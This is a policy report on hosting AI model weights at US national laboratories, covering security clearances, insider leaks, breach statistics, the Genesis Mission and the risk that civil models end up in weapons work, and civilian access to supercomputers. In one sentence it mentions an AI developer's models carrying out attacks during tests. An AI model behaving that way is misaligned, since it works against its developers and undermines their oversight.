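An air gap keeps outsiders away from a model's weights, but the people who run the computer can still access the weights. The laboratories screen these employees through security clearances, which give the government far more information about a person than a company can normally collect. The process is slow, and several of the laboratories' worst security failures involved people who had passed it.

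### How an engineer gets a Q clearance

Suppose Livermore wants to hire a machine-learning engineer to maintain a classified model. The laboratory must first show that the job requires access to secrets. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) forbids clearing people just to have a pool of cleared staff, or for classified work not yet specified. The engineer must be an adult US citizen and must fill in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, then check the answers against records and interview people who know the engineer.

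The next step is adjudication, the decision whether to grant the clearance. The Department of Energy (DOE) reserves this decision for trained federal employees, so the contractor that employs the engineer can't make it. If nothing in the file raises a concern, the official must approve the clearance. If something does, the official can demand an explanation, obtain a credit report, or arrange an interview or a mental health evaluation. Counterintelligence staff can advise on foreign ties, although dual citizenship alone does not count as a sign of spying. An engineer who faces refusal can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, this judge is a DOE attorney with a Q clearance.

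A clearance only makes its holder eligible to see classified information. Someone must still decide that the holder's work requires a particular file or model. This need-to-know rule applies even to members of Congress, who can see classified information without a background investigation. A senator could ask how a laboratory was using a classified model, but the Department of Energy might dispute the senator's need to know, and the senator's staff would have to go through the clearance process.

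The DOE used to reinvestigate cleared employees at regular intervals. It still collects a new questionnaire from them every five years, but it now monitors them mostly through automated checks of government and commercial databases. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), the DOE reinvestigates people only when it cannot resolve an alert or something they have reported about themselves. Decisions on Top Secret reinvestigations of its contractors' employees fell from 307 in the first quarter of 2025 to 44 in the last. ExecutiveGov reports that nearly 121,000 cleared people at the DOE are enrolled in continuous checks, but does not report how many have a Q clearance.

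### Waiting times and recruitment

There seems to be no reliable public average for how long a new Q clearance takes. The nearest equivalent elsewhere in government is Top Secret. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, from the PAC, the council that oversees vetting reform, gives a government-wide average of 205 days for a new Top Secret clearance, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. When defence officials included every case, new Top Secret clearances for contractors took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs. For the DOE, ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) gives early 2025 figures of 96 days for a new Secret clearance and 239 days for a Top Secret reinvestigation.

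Investigations have recently become much faster. The PAC's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* reports that Top Secret investigations averaged 57 days by the end of March 2026, again excluding the slowest 10%. But in the defence figures, the decision after the investigation now takes 126 days, longer than the investigation itself, which takes 97. The DOE is also handling more cases. It recorded 2,741 decisions on new Top Secret clearances for contractors' employees in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 50% more than in the first quarter.

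All these times may be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, mostly because officials had used the wrong calculation method. The officials said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

The investigation costs roughly $5,000 to $6,000 at government investigators' recent prices. Waiting can cost much more, since an engineer on $300,000 a year earns about $170,000 in 205 days. Some of that money is not wasted, because the engineer can do unclassified work in the meantime, but a company could offer the same person a job on its newest model next week. Because of the ban on clearing people in advance, the laboratory would also have no reserve of cleared AI engineers if the government suddenly moved a dangerous model into a classified building. It would have to borrow cleared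 staff from other projects or request temporary clearances, which the DOE allows in urgent cases.

The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the AI workforce. The research group MacroPolo found in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those from China have become US citizens and can apply, though close relatives abroad may lengthen the investigation. The DOE can give a non-citizen limited access to secrets, but only in rare cases where the work is urgent and no qualified citizen is available.

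### What vetting can detect

Vetting is good at finding things that leave a record, such as unpaid debts, criminal convictions and lies about past jobs. It also gives the government grounds to prosecute someone who lies later, whereas a private employer might only be able to fire them. Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos physicist who used machine learning to design materials, pleaded guilty in 2020 to a false statement about his contact with a Chinese recruitment programme.

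A background check can't predict what someone will do in ten years. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni worked at Los Alamos until 1988. About two decades later, he offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons, speaking to an FBI agent who was posing as a Venezuelan official. He had long since lost his access, but he still remembered what he had learned at the laboratory. Automated checks during employment might catch an arrest or a bankruptcy, but would miss a change of political loyalty that leaves no trace in a database.

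A defence official told the advisory committee that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This rate is weak evidence of how well the system works. It could be high because nearly all applicants are trustworthy, because unsuitable people rarely apply, or because the process misses some of them.

Stricter screening would catch more spies but would harm many loyal employees. After the scandals of 1999, the DOE asked the National Research Council to study lie detectors. The council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal people. If the threshold were set to flag only about 40 loyal people, the test would miss eight of the spies.

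Limiting the number of people with access avoids this trade-off. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of betraying the laboratory in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each person able to copy a model's weights had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, a purely illustrative figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9.5 per cent a year with 1,000 such people and 1 per cent with 100. A laboratory could keep this group very small, because few people need to be able to copy the weights, even if many need to query the model.

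### Wen Ho Lee and the Rudman report

In the 1990s the FBI investigated whether China had obtained the design of the W88, an American nuclear warhead. It came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos. Investigators could not show that Lee had given China anything. But in 1999 they discovered that he had copied weapons codes from the classified computer system to an unclassified one and to portable tapes, some of which they never found.

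Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee with 59 offences, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information and was released. The judge apologised to him for the government's conduct. A review for the Justice Department found that the DOE and the FBI had settled on Lee as a suspect too early and neglected other possible sources of the leak.

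The government badly mistreated Lee, whom it could not prove to be a spy. Los Alamos also failed for years to notice that some of its most sensitive software had left the classified network. Lee had started copying files in 1993. He had a legitimate reason to use the software, so neither the clearance requirement nor the need-to-know rule stopped him. An engineer who maintains an AI model would have similar access to its weights.

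In June 1999, a presidential advisory panel under former Senator Warren Rudman published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, a report on the laboratories. It blamed security failures on a confused bureaucracy in which many offices shared responsibility and few were held accountable. The panel judged the DOE "incapable of reforming itself" and recommended a semi-autonomous or fully independent agency for nuclear weapons. Congress created the NNSA that autumn, which is why most DOE officials can't give orders to the weapons laboratories.

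Arguments about organisation continued after the new agency was created. In 2014 another panel, which Congress had set up, concluded that the experiment with a semi-autonomous agency had failed. It found that the NNSA's relations with the rest of the department were still muddled and that mistrust between federal officials and the laboratories had grown.

### Missing disks and a shutdown

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff discovered that two hard drives were missing from a vault. The drives held nuclear weapons data for an emergency team that would disarm a stolen or improvised bomb. They turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area already searched. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, and nobody has publicly established who moved them. The DOE then tightened its rules for storing and signing out such drives.

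Four years later, two classified disks seemed to be missing, and in the same month a laser injured a student's eye. The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work in July 2004, and some of the riskiest activities did not resume until early 2005. Investigators eventually found that the disks had never existed, although staff had printed bar codes for them and entered them in the inventory.

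*Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Government Accountability Office, 2005) reports that the laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, while the NNSA estimated it at about $370 million. Neither figure was reliable, because the laboratory had not tracked the costs separately. The shutdown delayed almost all of the laboratory's most important programmes. The DOE also cut the University of California's fee for managing the laboratory by about two thirds.

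In the next case, classified material had actually left the laboratory. In October 2006, police on a drugs call in Los Alamos found more than 1,000 classified pages, on paper and on a portable memory device, in the home of a woman who had worked for a subcontractor scanning old documents for the laboratory's archive. She said she had wanted to catch up on work at home. Investigators found no sign that she had passed anything to a foreign country. She pleaded guilty to a minor offence and received probation.

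The DOE's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that the laboratory had failed to apply safeguards already in its own rules. In response, the Secretary of Energy removed the head of the NNSA, and the DOE proposed fines of $3 million for the University of California and $300,000 for the company that had taken over the contract. The laboratory reduced its stock of classified disks and drives from tens of thousands to a few thousand, which made inventories easier and left fewer items to lose.

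These reactions also damaged the workforce. After the Lee case, some Asian American academics called for a boycott of jobs at the weapons laboratories. In *Science and Security in the 21st Century* (2002), a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that distrust between scientists and security officials was harming both research and security. Nanos had publicly accused his staff of a cowboy attitude, and many of them resented it. Retirements rose in 2005, although the coming change of contractor also encouraged people to leave.

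Severe punishment can make security worse. Employees who expect to lose their jobs over an honest mistake may not report it, so security staff learn of it later or never. This would be a serious problem with model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place and an inventory would show nothing missing. The laboratory would depend heavily on engineers to admit that they had put a file on the wrong computer.

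### Recent intrusions and audits

In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at many organisations worldwide. The DOE confirmed that the attack had affected a very small number of its systems, including some at the NNSA, and attributed the limited damage partly to its use of Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw. Microsoft linked the wider campaign to groups in China. News reports said the attackers were not known to have obtained classified information, but the DOE does not seem to have published a full account. The affected systems were unclassified, which is consistent with air gaps protecting classified systems, but this is less reassuring for a model on the open networks of an Office of Science laboratory.

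Guards have failed too. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Inspector General found that guards had responded poorly and that important security equipment had been broken for months. Y-12 is not a laboratory, but it belongs to the same agency as the laboratories.

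Auditors have continued to find security weaknesses in reviews that were not prompted by thefts. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted some basic practices for managing cyber risk. In 2023 it found that the DOE had not completed the insider-threat programme it had started in 2014, partly because several offices shared responsibility for it. The Rudman panel had made much the same complaint 24 years earlier. The Inspector General's yearly reviews of unclassified systems have repeatedly found out-of-date software and poor control of user accounts.

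The security rules that the Department of Energy issued in August 2026 let local federal officials match protection to the danger at each site. This flexibility could help a laboratory protect AI weights, but it relies more on local judgement, which was often the problem at Los Alamos. The rules bind a contractor once they are in its contract. Fermilab, an Office of Science laboratory near Chicago, had them in its contract within two weeks, according to Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*.

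### Why breach counts mislead

AI companies have also had security failures. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In early 2024, a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks came after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders, as a company would have to do if it placed a copy at a laboratory.

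Insiders and hackers have also taken companies' secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI computers while secretly working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and stolen details of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had taken no customer data and had no ties to a foreign government.

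Some companies have since strengthened their security. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. It said this standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as states with an agent on the company's staff. Clearances are designed to guard against that kind of attacker, but at the laboratories they have often missed other dangers.

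The laboratories have many more embarrassing incidents on record, but this does not show that they are less secure. The number of publicly known breaches is roughly

*K* = *B* × *d* × *r*,

where *B* is the number of actual breaches, *d* is the share that the organisation detects and *r* is the share of those that become public. Suppose a laboratory has 10 breaches, detects 80 per cent of them and half of those become public. The public learns of four. A company with 20 breaches that detects 40 per cent, a quarter of which become public, will appear in the news only twice. It looks twice as safe as the laboratory, but it has had twice as many breaches.

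AI companies have difficulty detecting attacks, as Anthropic's late discovery of attacks by its own models during tests showed. The laboratories and the companies differ even more in what they disclose. The laboratories answer to congressional committees, the Inspector General and the Government Accountability Office, which publish many of their findings, although classification keeps some incidents secret. A private company can often keep quiet about a theft that does not involve personal data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, but it covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

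The laboratories also have a record of some 80 years, and foreign spies have targeted them throughout, whereas most leading AI companies are much younger and their most valuable models are newer still. In a fairer comparison, the same team of testers would attack a laboratory and a company with similar models, using the same time and budget, and measure how far they got and how soon anyone noticed. No laboratory or company appears to have published such a test.

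## Nuclear weapons work and the risk of militarization

Even a laboratory that kept all its secrets could use a scientific model for weapons work, which is the main business of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. This danger, usually called militarization, covers three effects that can occur independently.

Military money can change which questions scientists ask. A materials researcher who would have studied batteries might study warhead parts because grants are available for it. Good evidence of this would be a civil field losing projects or computing time to military topics while its researchers still wanted to do the civil work. A large military budget does not prove it, since the money may come on top of civil funding.

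Results from civil projects can also be used to design weapons, whatever the scientists who produced them intended. To show that this had happened, someone would have to trace a particular model, dataset or method from a civil project to a weapon's design. The Genesis platform keeps numbered versions of at least some models, which would help, but the records of the weapon's design would usually be classified.

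Finally, secrecy can spread to civil work. Researchers would notice datasets closing, papers waiting for security review and colleagues losing their accounts, and an auditor could count these cases. The best example so far is Venado's move to a classified network, a mild case because Los Alamos had planned it from the start.

### Weapons among the Genesis challenges

A week after President Trump signed the Genesis order, the NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas about AI. It openly described its part in the mission as including "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as well as work against proliferation (NNSA, 2025).

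The NNSA has a role in eight of the 26 challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. Three of the eight concern nuclear emergencies, the detection of proliferation and the tracing of nuclear material to its source. The other five serve the weapons complex. One would create a shared computer model of the laboratories that design weapons and the factories that make them, linking the two, and the DOE promises this will bring "a revolution in weapons design and production". In another, AI agents would invent and test ways to purify plutonium and pass the best to scientists, which the DOE expects to cut months of work to days.

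Journalists have counted the weapons challenges differently. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026) found seven on nuclear weapons and national security, while Nuclear Engineering International found three on weapons development and deterrence. The count depends largely on how one classifies work such as nuclear forensics. The DOE justifies tracing smuggled plutonium to its source partly by the threat of American retaliation, although the work sounds purely defensive. The share of challenges with a military purpose is therefore between 12 and 31 per cent.

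The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* has an expanded list of 33 challenges, including a new one called "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems". FedScoop describes its method as "agentic workflows", in which AI agents carry out a series of steps with little supervision. An agent might propose a shape for a component, simulate it, and revise it until the part is light and strong enough. The title does not limit the challenge to nuclear weapons.

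Nine of the 33 challenges come under the heading of protecting the nation, including one on the early detection of biological threats. The military is also involved in challenges under other headings. The Department of Defense would contribute equipment for testing drug candidates to a drug discovery challenge, which gives priority to drugs with "clinical and national security impact". Military money may benefit the public here, since an antiviral drug for soldiers would also help civilians.

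Genesis probably has not pushed the laboratories towards weapons topics. According to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), the DOE began choosing topics from 134 submissions in late 2024, about a year before the order. Of the 33 topics that passed the first review, nine came from the NNSA, again 27 per cent. IFP also notes that the first 26 challenges came largely from existing laboratory projects. The mission seems to have given the weapons laboratories a new name and new tools for work they already wanted to do.

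Brandon Williams, the NNSA's head, told an Amazon conference in June 2026 that while Darío Gil worked to bring industry into the mission, his own job was "to run the dark side of that", FedScoop reported. By "dark" he presumably meant secret rather than sinister, since he then talked about protecting the agency's assets and keeping pace with industry. The NNSA's own announcements are better evidence of its aims.

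### Aires Tide

In June 2026 the NNSA presented a vehicle called Aires Tide as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. It is a metal cone 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall that carries instruments to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. All three NNSA laboratories worked on it with the agency's factory in Kansas City.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team used AI tools to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including the positions of sensors and power connections. AI also helped the team make the vehicle more resistant to heat and stress. The design work used Venado and El Capitan. A 3D printer then produced the body in less than six days, as seven pieces nested inside one another.

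NNSA (2026) claims that this approach was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. According to Sandia's dates, the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, between October 2025 and March 2026. The process normally takes about two years, which suggests that the approach was just under five times faster. The two speed figures may refer to different stages of the work.

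Neither the NNSA nor Sandia gave the cost in dollars or separated the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing. Sandia credits a significant part of the saving to printing the seven pieces together, so human designers with the same printer might have achieved much of the improvement without AI.

The flight tests were modest. On 19 May, Sandia used a balloon to lift a half-scale version and dropped it over the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The NNSA reports two successful drops that month from 32,000 feet, or about 9,750 metres. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only

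√(2 × 9.8 × 9,750) ≈ 440 metres a second.

A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 metres a second, with about 250 times as much energy per kilogram as the vehicle had in the drops. The drops could show whether the vehicle flew steadily and whether its instruments worked, but not whether it would survive re-entry. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that it does not intend to put into production.

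The project is weaker evidence of militarization than it looks. It began in October 2025, before the Genesis order, and relied on the NNSA's own laboratories, factory and supercomputers. Fast flight tests also predate the project. The Kansas City National Security Campus's *KCNSC manufactures critical payload vehicle for test rocket* reports that Los Alamos flew a vehicle made in Kansas City on a suborbital rocket in June 2025. Weapons laboratories were using AI for weapons work, and there is no sign that a civil model or dataset was transferred to them. They did not hide the result, and the full-size vehicle went on display at a fair on the National Mall in Washington.

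But Sandia hopes the same methods will let engineers create "new weapons systems at far less time and expense". If they do, later weapons projects may use any helpful models the civil laboratories have built.

### Military shares of the money

The NNSA's share of the DOE's budget is large and growing, but its share of the department's AI spending could soon fall sharply. The table takes totals from Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), figures for each office from the Department of Energy, and AI spending from the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It excludes one-off money that Congress provided for 2026 in a separate tax and spending law.

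| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| DOE budget | $49.1 billion | $53.9 billion |
| NNSA budget | $25.4 billion | $32.8 billion |
| NNSA share of the DOE budget | 52% | 61% |
| DOE spending on AI | $889 million | $1,969 million |
| NNSA spending on AI | $283 million | $225 million |
| NNSA share of AI spending | 32% | 11% |

The NNSA's weapons programmes alone would receive about 51 per cent of the DOE's budget in 2027, up from just over 41 per cent. The administration wants to spend part of the NNSA's increase on "new warheads", according to Utility Dive.

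The NNSA's share of AI spending would fall mainly because the administration has requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Without that office, the NNSA's share would be 29 per cent. The White House's *The President's 2027 Budget* assigns the $1.2 billion to seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. If Congress agrees, most of the DOE's new AI money will go to laboratories that mainly do open research. The 2026 figure also slightly overstates the NNSA's share, because another DOE agency that spent $117.5 million on AI in 2025 had not yet determined its 2026 spending.

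The same request would cut the Office of Science's budget by 13 per cent. But the Office of Science and the new AI office together would have $8.34 billion, about 1 per cent more than the Office of Science had in 2026. The request would therefore move money from general research to AI within civil science, which could change what scientists study without serving any military purpose.

Money from the Department of Defense is harder to interpret. The department has committed over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion for the following year. Together, these commitments are about 30 per cent of what agencies outside the DOE have pledged to Genesis, if the two totals cover the same period. By comparison, the DOE's first call for projects offered $293 million.

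Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's research, told the conference where agencies announced their commitments that he was particularly interested in quantum technology and digital twins, which are computer models of real machines or factories. He also mentioned biomanufacturing and weak supply chains. Work on all of these has civil uses, so the military could influence research without anyone changing fields. A quantum physicist, for example, might choose a problem because the Pentagon would pay for it. There seems to be no public breakdown of what the money will buy.

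The first project awards show little military influence. The Department of Energy gave nuclear power, mineral extraction, chip design and fusion as examples when it announced the 278 projects. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects, on subjects that include fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). Here a civil programme is paying weapons laboratories to do civil work. But weapons research has its own budget and would not need to compete in such a call. The weapons budget is paying for the NNSA's trial with Amazon, for example. An agency spokesperson said the trial would inform the design of the broader Genesis initiative for national security, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*.

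### Civilian control since 1946

Americans have argued about military control of the laboratories since the end of the Second World War. An early atomic energy bill would have allowed serving officers to run the new programme, and many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilian commissioners. The commission took over the laboratories from the Army on 1 January 1947.

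The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, at first had custody of the finished bombs. The armed forces asked for them in 1948, and President Truman refused. But during the 1950s the government gradually transferred most of the weapons to the military, which wanted them ready for use at short notice. A scientific model could also pass from civilian to military control if officials came to regard it as essential in a crisis.

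Civilian control did not make the work peaceful. The stockpile grew from about a dozen weapons in 1947 to around 30,000 in the mid-1960s, while civilians ran the laboratories that designed them. Today the NNSA is also a civilian agency. Civilian custody of an AI model is therefore little evidence of whether the custodians would use it for weapons.

The weapons laboratories have also produced important civil science. The commission paid biologists to study how radiation damages genes, and some of this research continued at Los Alamos and Livermore under the DOE. GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, started at Los Alamos in 1982. The DOE began planning to sequence the human genome in 1986, and both laboratories mapped chromosomes for the project. In 1997 they combined their sequencing work with Lawrence Berkeley's in the Joint Genome Institute. The institute now belongs to Berkeley,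 and the DOE counts it among its main assets for the Genesis challenge on biotechnology.

This history suggests that a weapons laboratory can host civil research without stifling it. But the genome data were unclassified, the scientists involved wanted to publish them, and GenBank moved to the National Institutes of Health after about ten years. A model that a laboratory held because it was dangerous would be restricted from the start, and its custodians would have reasons to keep the restrictions.

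### Critics and defenders

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, is more worried about who chooses the research questions than about weapons. He argues in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) that science benefits from having thousands of people follow their own curiosity. Nobody planned the discovery of penicillin, for example. He thinks Genesis gives a few politicians and companies too much influence over what scientists study. Researchers could still ask other questions, but their work would be slower, less visible and harder to fund. Priorities may change with each administration, but the infrastructure remains and limits later choices.

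His main example is climate science, which he says the administration deliberately left out of Genesis. This is largely right, although the Genesis challenge on predicting water supplies would use the DOE's Earth system model to study clouds and water flows over weeks to years. The example shows political influence on research, but not militarization, because no military need explains the omission.

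Jeannot also predicts a split between researchers with access to such platforms and everyone else. The platforms would train their models on papers published by outsiders, who would be unable to use or check those models. Secrecy would make this worse, since a university physicist whose published work helped train a classified model might never learn what it had contributed to.

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at LawAI who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that much of the science the DOE wants to speed up is dual-use, meaning it has both civil and military uses. For example, a particle accelerator can help physicists understand how particles behave inside a weapon. If he is right, results will contribute to weapons even if nobody sets out to divert them. He also worries about biological research that could guide weapon makers, and wants some of the Genesis money to go to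 countermeasures and cybersecurity.

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, sees less of a break with the past. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told the magazine, and weapons designers have used computers for as long as computers have existed. He pointed out that nobody in government is proposing to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. He worries that officials might treat AI as an oracle when judging whether an attack has happened.

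The Office of Science laboratories have their own sites, staff and budgets, so defenders of laboratory custody can argue that they are separate from the NNSA, but the platform is less separate than the institutions. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes combining the "data, models, agents, experiments, and production" of the DOE and the NNSA. Tools have already moved between the two sides. URSA, an AI agent from Los Alamos, has helped design fuel capsules for fusion experiments, and the Department of Energy reports that researchers are now using a version of it on the shared platform. In that case a weapons laboratory helped civil science, but a tool developed for civil science could just as easily move to a weapons laboratory.

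Defenders can also argue that nuclear deterrence is a lawful public purpose. Congress funds it every year, and the House Armed Services Committee has approved a bill that would authorise about $32.8 billion for the NNSA in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Someone who believes that deterrence prevents wars should want weapons scientists to have good tools. This is a fair answer to people who object to all weapons work, but it does not explain why a vaccine model should be in the same institution. A virologist who supports deterrence may still not want the NNSA to decide who can use the model.

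A third reply is that companies sell to the military too, as with OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, so leaving a model with its developer would not keep it civil. But a company can refuse some military uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A laboratory contractor can hardly refuse the agency that owns its site and pays its staff. Moving a model from a company to a laboratory would therefore remove one possible check on its use. People who think an elected government should make such decisions may welcome that, but those who fear the government of the day will want to keep the check.

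### Keeping a shared model out of weapons work

Current law mostly limits civilian use of military resources, by reserving the NNSA's AI money for nuclear security. No comparable rule seems to keep weapons designers off the shared platform, and national security is one of the mission's stated purposes.

Physical separation would not be enough, because an air gap does not stop staff from bringing a civil model in. They could copy the weights onto an approved drive, carry it into the building, and train the copy further on data from old weapons tests. The civil version would keep working as before, so its users would notice nothing.

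Keeping a separate classified copy of the shared model would be the simplest way to stop secrecy from spreading. If the laboratories trained the shared model itself on Restricted Data, they would have to close it to most civilian researchers. But a separate copy makes it easier to use results in weapons. Someone who wants to limit militarization may have to decide whether that is worse than the spread of secrecy.

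To prevent both, a charter would have to control copying. Congress could forbid the NNSA to hold the weights or open accounts, put the model under a board that included outside scientists, and give an auditor access to the logs and to every copy. The ban would need to specify users and purposes rather than subjects, because a model of how metals behave under extreme pressure, for example, could help both a planetary scientist and a warhead designer.

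Under such a charter, the NNSA would have to build or buy its own version of anything useful, and civil researchers might lose the help of its specialists. Even a strict charter would not stop a Livermore physicist from reading what civil users published, and a later Congress could repeal it. The charter would be easiest to maintain for a model of plant growth, which weapons designers do not need. The pressure to make an exception would be much greater for a model of plasmas or explosives.

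### How other governments might see it

Foreign governments seem to have said little publicly about where the United States keeps its scientific models. *Inteligencia artificial, impresión 3D y supercomputadoras*, a page from Argentina's Universidad de la Defensa Nacional, presents Aires Tide as part of American nuclear weapons development, but one university page is weak evidence of what any government thinks. Japan, which has long renounced nuclear weapons, is cooperating with Genesis, as Jeannot notes, so the connection with weapons has not deterred every partner.

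A rival would probably be more suspicious of a model at an NNSA laboratory. Suppose its analysts start with a 30 per cent chance that a new American model is for weapons work. They believe that the government would put a weapons model at an NNSA laboratory 95 per cent of the time and a civil model there 20 per cent of the time. If they learn that the model is at Livermore, Bayes' rule raises their estimate to

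(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67.

If the model is at Oak Ridge instead, the estimate falls to about 3 per cent under the same assumptions. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much a civil location could reassure a rival.

The calculation assumes that the model is in only one place. But a model's weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied, so the same model could be at both Oak Ridge and Livermore. If the rival thinks that the United States would keep an open copy at Oak Ridge whether or not it had a secret one at Livermore, the open copy is no evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 30 per cent. To lower it, the United States would have to let inspectors look for other copies, and it would be very reluctant to admit them to the buildings where it designs warheads.

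## How civilian researchers obtain access

Most scientists who might want to use a laboratory's model work at universities, hospitals and companies. The DOE laboratories already share their largest open computers with these scientists, and the rules for that access are the best available guide to how the laboratories would share a model.

### Winning time on an open supercomputer

Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne are the fastest American supercomputers open to outside researchers. The Department of Energy (DOE) awards up to 60 per cent of their time through a yearly competition called INCITE. Teams had to apply by 15 June 2026 for time in 2027, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026).

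Panels of scientists from the applicants' discipline judge the research, while the computing centres judge whether the team's software is ready for such a large machine. The review takes four months, and researchers from any country may apply, according to INCITE (2025). A committee picks the winners, the DOE announces them in November, and work starts in January. The winners' institutions sign a user agreement, and team members get accounts to submit jobs remotely. They pay nothing if they intend to publish the results. A company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost of the machine time.

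Awards are measured in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour's use of a node, one of the thousands of linked computers that make up a supercomputer. A million node-hours would occupy all of Frontier for a little over four days. Projects usually receive 500,000 to a million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access*. The table compares INCITE's latest figures with those in HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* and Newswise's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 56 projects*.

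| Award year | Proposals | Awards | Rejected | Node-hours requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 97 | 56 | 42% | 102 million |
| 2024 | 108 | 75 | 31% | 103.5 million |
| 2026 | 143 | 75 | 48% | 141 million |

Demand grew by about a third between 2024 and 2026, but the number of awards stayed at 75, so nearly half of the teams that apply now get no award.

The DOE also runs a smaller competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). It favours risky projects close to the department's mission, responses to national emergencies, and projects that bring new people to large-scale computing, according to DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. In the latest round with published results, the Department of Energy (2025) awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, an average of about 680,000 each. The department does not seem to have published the number of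 applicants, so ALCC's rejection rate cannot be compared with INCITE's. For the year starting in mid-2026, DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offered about 37 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and the smaller Polaris, plus additional time on Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley.

### Access through Genesis

The Genesis Mission is much harder to get into than INCITE. Its first call drew more than 5,000 applications for 278 places, so about 94 per cent were rejected. Rescale (2026), a company on one of the winning teams, put the number of applications above 8,000, which would raise the rejection rate to more than 96 per cent. That figure comes from a company press release, which is weak evidence, and it may include preliminary applications. The comparison with INCITE is a little unfair, because Genesis offers research funding, which almost all researchers want, while INCITE offers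 only computing time to teams that can use a supercomputer.

Once a winning team has its accounts, the American Science Cloud lets it use the project's resources for goals "within an approved scope". That phrase could be the basis of a rule against misuse.

The Genesis Mission Consortium is a separate way to take part. Darío Gil told FedScoop that it had about 40 member organisations in July 2026 and around 70 by November. Companies use it to contribute to the mission, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology intends to join. Membership may help an organisation find partners for a proposal, but there is no public sign that it gives the organisation's scientists accounts on the cloud.

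The DOE also plans to offer fellowships to about 100 domestic doctoral students, each of whom would spend time at a national laboratory or user facility and at a company, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026). The programme could cost up to $100 million. The plan includes $20 million for fiscal 2027, and the rest depends on Congress.

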